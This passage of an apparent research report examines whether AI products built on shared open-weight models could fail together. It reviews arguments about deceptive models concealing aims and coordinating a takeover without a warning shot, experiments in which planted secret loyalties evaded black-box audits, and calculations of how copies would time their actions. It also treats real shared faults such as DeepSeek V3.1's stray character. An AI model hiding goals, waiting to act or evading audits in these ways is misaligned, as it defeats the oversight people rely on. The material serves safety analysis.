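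In Christiano's scenario, society eventually reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. From then on, the systems stand to gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour. He expected the failures to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems would fail, which would make conditions stranger for the rest and cause more of them to fail.

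That story combines two mechanisms that reactor engineers treat separately. The change in incentives is a common cause, since it affects every influence-seeking system at once, while the spreading disturbance is a domino effect. The crisis also partly serves as a signal. Christiano's systems need not share weights, because he was describing an economy of different ones. In the comments under the post, he added that failure should come soon after it becomes possible, though his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

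### Hubinger's argument from similarity

In a 2020 post, Evan Hubinger, who later led the *Sleeper Agents* study, predicted that advanced AI systems would be very alike. Because training a model costs far more than running it, he expected most organisations to copy or license an existing model and fine-tune it. He expected those that trained their own to imitate whatever had already worked. The thousands of derivatives of Qwen and Llama fit his prediction about copying and fine-tuning fairly well.

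Hubinger was concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want because that helps it pursue some other aim later. A deceptive system whose aim no other system shares might have to act before it was ready, because another deceptive system could act first or because its operator was about to replace it. These pressures matter much less if every system has the same aim. All of them can wait for the best moment, and people would find it far harder to recover if they all acted together. Hubinger therefore thought a warning shot unlikely.

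For products on one base model, his argument needs four things to be true:

1. **Shared aims.** The copies push towards the same result.
2. **Survival.** Fine-tuning at thousands of companies leaves the aim in place.
3. **Patience.** Each copy can conceal the aim and do nothing about it until the time is right.
4. **Common judgement.** Copies in different products conclude at about the same time that the moment has come.

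Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disputed much of this in the comments, and Hubinger answered him.

### Shared aims and fine-tuning

Identical weights don't guarantee a shared aim. Suppose the insurer's copy tends to bring as much money as it can under its own control. The hospital's copy has the same tendency, but "its own control" refers to a different bank account. Shah pointed out that identical systems with such preferences, which philosophers call indexical, could still come into conflict. He added that humans are built very much alike and often fail to cooperate. Hubinger agreed that AI systems would probably have some indexical preferences, but expected them to be much more alike than people and to cooperate well despite those preferences.

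Conflict between copies would not prevent a simultaneous failure, because 10,000 copies could each rob their own operator on the same day. But it would give each copy less reason to wait. A copy that expects another to take the money first has a reason to hurry, and a copy that its operator is about to delete can't rely on the others to achieve its goals.

Shah's main objection was that a model's alignment depends heavily on how it is fine-tuned, and he expected systems to share algorithms but not fine-tuning data. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough to do every task, fine-tuning only tells it which task to do and doesn't change whether it is really trying to do what people ask. When Shah asked what separated such a system from the language model GPT-3, Hubinger said roughly that it would be a coherent optimiser, meaning a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal,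 but that he was "pretty uncertain" about this.

Evidence on planted behaviours supports neither Shah nor Hubinger fully, since further training erased some of the behaviours and left others working. Shah has the stronger case on whether fine-tuning can change a model's broader conduct. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models only on examples of insecure code, and the models went on to endorse violence and to assert that AIs should enslave humans. So one company's derivative can go wrong while others from the same base model behave well, which makes a family of products less uniform than Hubinger supposed. But claims letters are very different from insecure code, and the insurer's training would probably leave an inherited aim in place, as it does most other flaws.

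### Whether a warning would come first

Shah thought Hubinger was assuming that any system able to deceive people could also hide the fact. He listed five ways a warning could still come. The last column of the table below is a rough judgement of how each applies to products built on an open base model.

| How the warning comes | Hubinger's view | On an open base model |
|---|---|---|
| Systems too crude to have real aims do something bad, which shows what better ones would do | Unsure, but would not call it a warning shot for deception | Likely, because many widely used models are small and crude |
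| A deceptive system tries something and people catch it | Less likely if the systems are alike, because a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle | Depends on whether copies agree on the moment |
| A system facing replacement tries a plan that will probably fail | Less likely, because the replacement would have similar aims | More likely than he assumed, because an operator can switch to another developer's model |
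| A person demonstrates the hidden aim convincingly | Unaffected, but not a warning shot because no harm has occurred | Easier than for a closed model, because anybody can study the weights |
| Another AI system demonstrates it | Unlikely, because all the systems would be aligned or none would | Possible, if the other system has a different base |

Shah accepted that similarity makes the last route less likely, but thought it had basically no effect on the other four. Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "warning shot". Hubinger wanted it to mean obvious real-world harm from a deployed model. He compared catching a deceptive model in the laboratory to understanding reactor meltdowns in theory, without an example like Chernobyl. Shah also counted laboratory evidence if it was strong enough to convince experts.

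They also disagreed about whether the argument needs a sudden jump in ability. Shah thought it did, because the copies would have to go from barely deceiving anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover, with nothing visible in between. A third participant in the thread replied that no jump is necessary, because three abilities could all grow smoothly: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether a takeover would succeed. If the copies became good at deception and at judging their chances before they were able to take over, they would make their first attempt only when it was likely to work. The participant compared them to sailors planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until they are strong enough, so the captain gets no small, failed mutiny as a warning.

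Shah found it plausible that nobody would see a failed takeover first, but he didn't accept that there would be no smaller deceptions. Humans often deceive each other over money and jobs without waiting until they can seize the world, and he saw no reason AI systems would be different. The other participant answered that a system caught embezzling would lose the money and get shut down, so a patient one wouldn't embezzle.

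Shah estimated the chances of several kinds of warning, assuming that progress was smooth and that people had not yet solved the problem by the time AI systems were capable enough to do the damage deliberately. He gave a 95% chance of minor deceptions that reduce trust, such as an assistant saying it can't use a scheduling tool when it can. He gave 90% for something like embezzlement by an AI running a company, 60% for a disaster that would be huge news, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much the chance of a warning depends on its size.

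Small warnings also have to reach someone who understands them, and separate operators would probably log them as unrelated bugs.

### One policy in 10,000 places

The remaining premise, common judgement, would let copies act together without a signal. A language model's weights fix how likely each continuation is for any given input. If two copies receive exactly the same input, run on the same software and always choose the most likely continuation, they give the same answer. They would therefore agree, without communicating, on whether now is a good time to act.

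People sometimes speak of many copies as one mind. In Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, a forecaster, imagines one to five companies, each with a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs, and describes them as "basically 10 minds". That seems a fair description of the copies' values, but they don't have the same information.

The insurer's copy sees claims, while the hospital's sees letters. Their system prompts describe different jobs, and one may have a search tool that the other lacks. To judge whether a joint attempt would work, each would need to know roughly how many other copies exist and what they can control. Even Hugging Face doesn't know how many there are, so a copy would have to guess from old training data and whatever came through its own product, which would differ from one product to the next. Most operators also let the software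 pick among likely continuations at random, which makes the copies' outputs differ further.

A toy model gives a rough idea of how far differences between copies would spread out their actions. Suppose each copy acts once it estimates its chance of success at more than 80%. Part of that estimate is common to all copies and rises by one percentage point a month as AI systems take over more work. The rest varies between copies, with a standard deviation of five points. The times at which the copies act would then have a standard deviation of five months. Among 10,000 copies, the earliest would act about 19 months before the median one, and about 80 would act at least a year before it. For 95% of the copies to act within the same week, the standard deviation of the local part would have to shrink to about 0.06 points.

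Those 80 early cases would be the warning shots that Hubinger thought would never come, though people might not recognise them.

A crisis changes the result. If the common part of the estimate sat at 50% and a war or a huge cyberattack pushed it to 85% overnight, almost no copies would act before that night and about 8,400 would act after it. This is close to the moment Christiano described. Copies acting on their own judgement would then be responding to a public event, so the limits of the public-event route apply here too. If only 30% of the products received the news promptly, about 2,500 would act.

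Copies waiting to act together would also have to avoid acting too early across a very large number of requests. If the 10,000 products each handle 1,000 requests a day, that is 10 million in all, and one error in every million requests would produce ten premature acts a day. Keeping the average below one a year would take an error rate of less than one in 3.6 billion. If people recognised only one premature act in 100 for what it was, an error rate of about one in 36 million would still produce one recognised case a year. These rates treat every request as an equal opportunity to act, but most requests offer a copy nothing worth doing. A model that reasoned carefully about risk might also make far fewer mistakes than one that follows a crude learned habit.

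Hubinger's answer to Shah does not address another weakness of common judgement. He may be right that a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle, but copies that share the same judgement also make the same mistakes. If thousands of copies mistook an ordinary power cut for the collapse of civilisation, they would all act on that mistake and fail together. The failure would be damaging, but it would also be an unmistakable warning.

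### Secret loyalties

Someone could also give a model a hidden aim on purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists secret loyalties among the main ways AI could help a small group seize power. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed tendency, deliberately given to a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. That actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or a single executive.

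Kwon and colleagues describe two ways in which secret loyalties vary. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty affects the model's behavior. A narrow loyalty needs a specific trigger, such as a password, while a model with a broad one assesses every interaction for a chance to help the principal. Action breadth is the range of things the model may do, from one fixed response to whatever it judges would help most. A backdoor that activates on a certain date is narrow in both respects. To act together without a signal, copies would need a loyalty with at least broad activation, and Kwon and colleagues treat it as an open question whether anyone can build one with current methods.

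At least one deployed model has had an undisclosed leaning. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from what the model knew about its own origins. The model was not plotting or waiting for a particular moment, but it deferred to one person without anyone sending it a trigger.

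#### The Qwen experiment

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow secret loyalties into three open-weight Qwen2.5 models to test ways of detecting such loyalties. They fine-tuned the models, which had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on about 60,000 invented conversations. If a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit a certain politician, the models were meant to encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise, they were meant to behave as ordinary assistants.

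All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that fitted the description. An AI judge scored the conversations and tended to overcount slightly, so the true figure is probably a little lower. A simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase reached 100% after fewer than 1,000 training examples. A loyalty that depends on recognising a situation therefore seems much harder to instil than one that depends on a fixed phrase, and it would presumably be harder still if the model also had to judge when to act.

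Lamerton and Roger then tried to uncover the loyalties as an auditor would. They used five methods that need only the model's text, such as asking it outright about hidden loyalties or starting its answer for it, and made 30 attempts per method on each model. When the auditor didn't know which politician the loyalty served, every attempt failed, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation would bring the loyalty out. Zero successes in 30 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10% for a single method. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questions worked 10 to 17% of the time on the three models. Without the name, an automated auditing agent called Petri did no better than the five methods.

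Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations into ordinary ones and had another model rate samples for how worrying they looked. When one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven samples with the worst rating came from the harmful set. When one in 32 was harmful, one of the three samples with the worst rating came from the harmful set, which they consider enough to prompt an investigation. The insurer couldn't have made this check, because a company that downloads open weights usually doesn't get the training data.

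#### How far this is from copies acting together

These models respond to what one user says in one conversation. If 10,000 products contained such a loyalty, they would show it at different times, depending on when a user triggered it. The experiment did not require a model to estimate its chances of success or delay acting.

The loyalty was also unreliable outside the conversations it was built for. When Petri was told the politician and the circumstances and ran its own conversations, the three models showed the loyalty in 40 to 50% of them. Versions trained on the more diluted data did so in at most 3%. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of the same tests, so the smallest model's result is very weak evidence that training made it loyal. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources could make the behaviour more reliable.

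Anyone who wanted such a model to wait would also have to deal with false alarms. In conversations that looked similar but lacked the decisive feature, the three models still showed the loyalty 1.5 to 2.5% of the time. Those conversations were deliberately confusing, so ordinary requests would set it off far less often, but the rate would have to fall from about one in 50 to one in tens of millions.

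*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a thorough search for secret loyalties would involve a short list of likely principals: about 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 if every insider at the leading laboratories is included. Lamerton and Roger are less optimistic, because an auditor has to test each principal under each possible circumstance. At 20 audits per combination, 25 principals and 100 circumstances would take 50,000 audits. The list is longer for an open-weight model, since anybody can fine-tune the weights and upload the result. But a loyalty planted that way would reach only that derivative's users.

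According to the same post, a loyal AI would behave well for a long time and act only when it had enough leverage. It would be easier for a human principal to wait, pick the moment and send the trigger, as in the deliberate-message route, because the 10,000 copies would not have to agree on anything. An AI that chose its own moment would mainly be useful to a principal who could not reach the products or feared that someone would trace the message.

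## What recorded shared failures show

Copies that choose when to act are still hypothetical, and the shared failures on record are simpler. The clearest one in an open-weight model did little harm, but two older failures, a crop disease and a software outage, each cost billions in today's money.

### The stray character in DeepSeek V3.1

DeepSeek put the weights of V3.1 on Hugging Face on 20 August 2025, according to NVIDIA (2025), which began offering the model on its own machines six days later. By then, users were already complaining that the model sometimes inserted the Chinese character 极, which means "extreme", into code or ordinary text. They saw it on several hosting services and in copies they ran themselves. One user asked on the model's Hugging Face discussion page whether others had noticed the problem with "极", "極" and "extreme".

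極 is the traditional form of 极. A bug that garbled text on its way to the screen would be very unlikely to produce the same word in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. The fault also appeared on machines run by different companies, so it was almost certainly in the model's weights.

Reports of how often the character appeared varied between hosts, and some users found it rarer on DeepSeek's own service than elsewhere. No test seems to have sent every host the same requests, so the size of the difference is unknown. Small differences in how hosts round numbers or choose among likely continuations could explain it. As an invented example, if the character had a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing at each token, a program of 2,000 tokens would have a 2% chance of containing it. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 18%. Coding agents would be affected most because they write so much.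 An agent that writes 50,000 tokens in a session would have a 39% chance of inserting the character at least once, even at the lower rate.

A stray character that a reader can ignore in a sentence makes a file path wrong. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs* (2025), a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user reported that 极 often appeared in file paths when the agent edited existing files, and ticked the box for "Cursor is unusable".

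DeepSeek (2025) released corrected weights, called V3.1-Terminus, on 22 September, 33 days after the original. In its English announcement, DeepSeek promised "no more random chars". In the Chinese version, on its documentation site, it said only that the update had eased the problem. It also wrote of "reducing" abnormal characters on the model card, the page that describes the weights on Hugging Face. The two more cautious versions are probably more accurate. DeepSeek gave no cause in any of them, so explanations such as dirty training data are guesses.

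V3.1 and Terminus share a base, V3.1-Base, so DeepSeek reduced the fault without replacing the base. This suggests that the fault either arose in later training or was weak enough for later training to suppress.

#### Products that still ran the old weights

DeepSeek switched its app, website and paid service to Terminus together, but everyone else had to switch separately. The Cursor user already knew that Terminus fixed the problem and was asking Cursor to adopt it. Sanjeed, replying for Cursor on 29 September, passed the report to the team. The next day a colleague, Rie, suggested installing version 1.7 of the editor to see whether the problem remained. The thread closed without an answer, so it doesn't show when Cursor stopped using the old weights.

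An operator could easily have missed the fix. The Hugging Face question about 极 drew six reactions and one reply, while a complaint about the model's censorship drew 13 replies. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus* (2025), a product page last updated on 7 October, mentions character problems in earlier versions. But in September 2026 DeepSeek's own page for V3.1 mentioned neither the fault nor the fix, and still offered the faulty weights. It showed 229,363 downloads in the previous month, whereas in late July the page for Terminus had shown 12,670. Automatic downloads may account for much of that gap, but a lot of software was still fetching the faulty version a year after the fix.

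Terminus had a defect of its own, since some of its parameters do not follow the number format DeepSeek intended. DeepSeek disclosed this on the model card and promised to correct it in a later release. Weeks earlier, a user had asked about what looks like the same defect in V3.1.

Users spotted the stray character quickly because it looked out of place. In the earlier formula for time to discovery, d (the share of failures that somebody recognises) was unusually high. If V3.1 had inserted a wrong digit instead, many operators would have taken it for an ordinary mistake. Mild language mixing had also appeared in a related model without attracting much attention. *Diamonds in the rough (2025)*, a study of AI feedback on game ideas, found Chinese characters mid-sentence in 3 of 30 outputs from a version of DeepSeek-R1. With so few outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%.

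### Two flaws that are harder to notice

A tokenizer's table can include pieces of text that hardly occur in the training data, so the model never learns what they mean. Researchers first found such pieces, called anomalous or glitch tokens, in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) describes a search for them in DeepSeek's models. The test, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in a note on the work, tells the model to repeat a string and nothing else. The search covered 70,698 of the 128,000 tokens and left out most of the Chinese ones, because the table often cuts Chinese characters into parts that mean nothing alone.

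One anomalous token is " Nameeee", which begins with a space. V3 mistook it for emoji, symbols or abbreviations. R1 sometimes read it as the marker that ends its reasoning, and its output then became confused. Perhaps a hundred other anomalous tokens are words in Cebuano and other languages.

According to the article, every anomalous token in V3 carries over to R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 much further. This excludes the smaller models distilled from R1, because they are closer to the Qwen and Llama models DeepSeek built them on. So k was close to 1 between V3 and R1 despite that training. This fits the earlier evidence that training mostly doesn't change what its examples don't cover.

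Ordinary messages almost never contain these strings, so *a* stays close to zero. But pasting the whole article into DeepSeek consistently made the model stop behaving like an assistant, and it could repeat itself endlessly. A product that found the article through a web search might fail in the same way. One reader pointed out that the search for these tokens did not compare DeepSeek with GPT or Llama models, so it can't show whether DeepSeek has more of them than other models do.

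The other flaw affects long documents. To save memory, DeepSeek-V4 compresses most of what it has read in groups of four tokens. In *Periodic Weak Spots*, Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) showed that a fact's position within its group affects whether the model can find it. They gave the models 128,000-token prompts containing about 16,000 pairs of items and asked for the partner of one item near the middle. Accuracy differed by up to 40.2 percentage points depending on the item's position in its group. Later training narrowed the gap in every model that could be compared, but it remained large in the V4 models.

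In another test, the team had V4 complete a line of DeepSeek's own code. As they lengthened a decorative comment above the code one token at a time, the model's answer switched between the correct "8" and an incorrect "32" every two tokens. Unlike a stray 极, the incorrect 32 looks like normal code.

To check that compression was the cause, Zhu and colleagues trained small models that differed almost only in whether they used compression. All the compressed models had weak spots that repeated at regular intervals, and the uncompressed ones did not. One compressed model almost matched its uncompressed counterpart in average accuracy, so an operator comparing average scores would have seen no reason for concern. But at its worst position it found the answer 9.9% of the time, against 58.4% for the uncompressed model.

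Nearly every product that gives V4 long documents encounters this flaw, but the products would not all fail at the same time. The insurer's claim number falls on a weak spot in one document and the hospital's patient number in another, so the errors look independent. A shared software update that added one token to every prompt would shift the text in all the products at once, helping some requests and harming others. Zhu and colleagues did not study harm in real products, so h is unknown.

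### The corn blight of 1970

Seed companies produce hybrid corn by crossing two different lines, and the plants that bear the seed must not pollinate themselves. For decades, crews prevented this by removing the tassels by hand. In the 1950s and 1960s, breeders replaced most of that work with an inherited trait, Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which stops a plant from making working pollen. By 1970, about 85% of American hybrid corn carried it. Farmers bought hybrids under many brand names, bred for different soils and seasons, but most of them had inherited the same trait unchanged from the mother plant.

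The trait also made the plants very sensitive to a toxin from one strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Scientists in the Philippines had reported in the early 1960s that corn with the trait was unusually susceptible to the disease. American tests did not find the same weakness, probably because the strain was not yet common in the United States.

The disease spread through windborne spores. It was spreading in Florida early in 1970 and reached the Corn Belt by summer and Canada by about September. Some southern fields lost their entire crop, and the national loss was about 15% of the crop, worth roughly $1 billion at the time. Dry weather in the western Corn Belt, the disease's late arrival in the north, and the 15% of corn without the trait all limited the damage.

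Farmers couldn't replace a crop already in the ground. Seed companies went back to removing tassels and grew extra seed over the winter in warmer places such as Hawaii. They still didn't have enough resistant seed for every farm in 1971, but better weather kept losses small. The trait was mostly gone from the seed supply by 1972, two years after the epidemic.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

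CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs in the core of Windows. From February 2024, one part of the program expected 21 input values, but another part supplied only 20. Several updates in March and April caused no problems because none of them made the program read the missing value.

At 04:09 universal time on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that made its security program try to read memory it wasn't allowed to access, which crashed Windows. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, an average of about 109,000 for each minute the update was available. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

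Machines that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux computers. Many customers had chosen to stay one version behind on the main program, but that did not protect them because the setting did not apply to this kind of update.

Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, so technicians had to visit them one by one and delete a file. CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back after six days and about 99% after ten. Ten days is almost 200 times as long as the update was available.

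### The cases in the report's terms

The same four quantities apply to all five cases, although the unit is a field of corn in one and a computer in another.

| Case | N | a | k | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray character in V3.1 | Products on V3.1, number unknown | Near 1, since ordinary use was enough | Near 1 on unchanged weights | High for interrupted coding, near 0 for lasting damage |
| Anomalous tokens | Products on V3 and R1 | Near 0 unless somebody sends them | Near 1 from V3 to R1 | Probably very low |
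| Weak spots in V4 | Products that give V4 long documents | Near 1 | High, though later training reduces the effect | Unknown |
| Corn blight | Fields with the Texas trait, about 85% of the crop | High in the South, lower farther north and west | 1 | About 0.18 when multiplied by a |
| CrowdStrike outage | Windows machines with the faulty program, number unpublished | Share that received the update in 78 minutes | 1 | 1 |

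The 0.18 for corn is the average share of the harvest lost in vulnerable fields, calculated by dividing the 15% national loss by the 85% of the crop that was vulnerable. For CrowdStrike, every machine that met the trigger crashed, so 8.5 million is N × a. There is no public figure for N, so a cannot be calculated separately.

Both disasters followed a long quiet period. Texas-trait corn grew on American farms for years before the dangerous strain became widespread, and the crop was then exposed to it within one growing season. The CrowdStrike mistake sat on customers' machines for about five months, and the machines then received the update that triggered it within 78 minutes. V3.1 had no quiet period because ordinary use exposed the fault almost immediately, and people could complain before most operators had adopted the model. This pattern fits the earlier calculation of chance encounters,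 though five cases can't confirm it.

The corn case is the closer match for open weights after release. A seed company couldn't recall planted seed, just as DeepSeek can't recall downloaded copies of V3.1. But an operator who knows about the problem can replace software in an afternoon, while a farmer has to wait for the next spring. The CrowdStrike case is more like a closed model or an automatic update, where one company can send a fault or a fix to every customer at once.

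### The missing case

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a hidden trigger in open weights doing serious harm across independent companies' products. Each case above lacks at least one of these elements. The V3.1 failure involved shared weights and independent operators, but no hidden trigger and little harm. In the CrowdStrike case, a dormant flaw was triggered and did enormous harm, but the flaw was in ordinary code. The laboratory backdoors described earlier had hidden triggers but harmed no one. Attacks through code, such as the malicious LiteLLM release, did not depend on the weights.

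Matsuoka's review, the closest thing to a search of the record, found no such outbreak among connected agents. Simultaneous failure is a slightly different event, because products that download the same flawed weights can fail together without spreading the fault to each other.

The lack of recorded harmful shared failures among open language models is evidence against frequent failures of this kind, but it is little help in telling whether they are rare or impossible. Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, so open language models have been in wide use for nearly 200 weeks. If a harmful common cause arose somewhere among them in one week out of 100, the chance of seeing none so far would be about 14%. At one week in 1,000, it would be 82%.

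Both figures assume that somebody would have recognised the event, but few shared flaws are likely to be as recognisable as V3.1's stray character. If people recognised only one in ten events, the chance of having none on record would be 82% even at the higher rate.

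## Whether using different models makes failures independent

A company that worries about a flaw in its base model can also run a second model. If companies chose many different models, a flaw in one could reach only some of the 10,000 products. The protection depends on the kind of flaw. Different models make many of the same ordinary mistakes, but they are much less likely to contain the same planted trigger.

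### What sharing costs without any trigger

A shared model can make decisions worse even if it never fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for firms that hire from the same pool of candidates.

Suppose the insurer and the payroll firm each need an accountant, and three people apply. Ana would be worth 3 to either firm, Ben 2 and Cora 1, but neither firm knows this. Each firm's recruiter ranks the applicants with some error and puts Ana first 57% of the time. The firms hire in random order, and whichever goes second takes its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

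Now suppose both firms replace their recruiters with one ranking tool of the same accuracy. The firm that hires second always finds its first choice gone, whereas with separate lists its first choice is often still available. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the two hires are worth 4.48 in total with separate recruiters and 4.43 with the shared tool.

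With a slightly better tool, which puts Ana first 60% of the time, each firm does better using the tool whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Their hires are then worth 4.478 in total, just under the 4.483 they would have got from two recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a tool exists for any level of recruiter accuracy, provided the ranking errors meet two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either must be better on average than the second choice on the same ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate.

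The loss is small in the calculated examples. In one it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. A much more accurate tool more than makes up for it. The loss arises only when firms compete for the same thing, which the insurer and the hospital mostly don't.

To measure the harm to people whom every system fails, Bommasani and colleagues divide the share of such people by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three banks each wrongly turn down 20% of good borrowers and their mistakes are independent, all three would reject 0.8% of those borrowers. If all three actually reject 4%, the ratio is 5.

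In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) respond to the worry about exclusion by arguing that a shared hiring algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs, so about as many applicants end up without one, though perhaps different people. This is a good reply for jobs, but it doesn't apply to failing products, because nothing limits how many can fail in one week. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument is weaker where no such limit exists, as with film awards, which could all go to the same actor.

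### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one test, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another test, with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

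Two Llama models, one of them a vision model based on the other's family, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Agreement that close might mean that two models share an undisclosed base, as in the case of Composer 2, but it doesn't prove it.

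More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for operators, who would naturally choose the most accurate models for both their product and its backup. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

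Kim's statistic leaves out how often two models fail on the same question. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a measure that also includes this. They compared 38 models on ten tests and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. They corrected for each model's error rate and for how often the other models chose each wrong answer. A score of zero means the two models agreed on wrong answers no more than chance would predict.

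Tieman and Markou also found that they could predict this score from unrelated text. A compression program stores repeated patterns only once, so if two models write in similar patterns, their two answers compressed together take up little more space than one answer alone. After correcting for similarity that came only from using the same characters in the same proportions, they found an average score of 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. An operator could run this check on two models without seeing their weights. But even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce, and nobody has yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

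Correlation treats each error as a number and asks whether two models' errors rise and fall together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A simple formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

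effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Three judges with a pairwise correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, since 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4. The denominator is the same factor that widened the spread of failures among the 10,000 products.

The errors of leading models and small open-weight models were only weakly correlated (0.07). Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. The majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was still slightly more accurate than that of the mixed group (93.3% against 91.5%), so the extra independence did not make up for the small models' weaker judgment.

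*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in forecasting 568 yes-or-no questions. An error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". These correlations overstate what the models have in common, because chance in the outcome affects every model's error. Suppose many events each have a true chance of 50%, and two forecasters make independent guesses that are typically ten points off. Their errors would still correlate at about 0.96, since both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. A better sign of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

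#### The same base against a different one

Three of these studies allow a rough comparison of copies or close relatives of one model with models in general. The last row comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a test of rough numerical estimates.

| What the number counts | Same base or close relative | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 0.97 for the Llama pair | 0.60 on average |
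| Correlation of errors in judging answers (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.36–0.39 for one base trained twice | 0.24 on average |
| Correlation of errors in rough estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.91 for repeated answers | 0.59 |

Using different models lowers the figure in every row but leaves it well above what independence would give. In the last row, thirty answers from different models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, compared with about 1.1 for thirty answers from a single model by the same formula. These tests all gave the models identical questions, but the insurer's and the hospital's products mostly receive different inputs, so their ordinary errors should coincide less often.

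Shared training data explains some of the failures that different models have in common. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates errors caused by chance in training from errors caused by gaps in the data. Retraining on the same data can help with chance errors but can't fill a gap. If a kind of customer makes up one in 1,000 cases, a random set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none. Every model trained on that set may then fail on that kind of customer. With 5,000 examples, the chance of a gap falls to 0.7%. The theory concerns simple yes-or-no classifiers, but language models trained on overlapping parts of the internet could have common gaps for the same reason.

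### Why a planted trigger is different

These correlations don't measure whether models share backdoor triggers, and two models could share most of their ordinary errors without sharing any trigger. They can both fail a hard legal question because the wrong option is tempting or because both learned from the same misleading pages. Neither cause would put a backdoor planted in one developer's weights into another's.

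Products built on different models can still fail together. Two developers may collect the same poisoned web pages, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites research showing that poisoning web-scale training data is practical at modest cost. One model may have been trained on another's answers, which is probably how the Tibet effect got into a smaller model distilled from R1. Two products with different brand names may also have the same base model. And some input weaknesses carry over between unrelated models, as the jailbreak experiments showed. Ghanem suggests planting harmless marker text in public sources and checking which models pick it up, to estimate roughly how much data they share.

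If a trigger affects only one base, spreading products across several bases considerably limits the damage in any one week. Suppose the 10,000 products are split evenly among ten bases, and each base independently has the same one-in-a-hundred chance each week of a common cause that makes 10% of its products fail. The average is still 10 failures a week, but the failures are much easier to deal with because a typical bad week has about 100 of them instead of 1,000. Bad weeks come about every ten weeks instead of every hundred, and the standard deviation of weekly failures falls from 99.5 to about 31.

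### Backups and checkers on the same base

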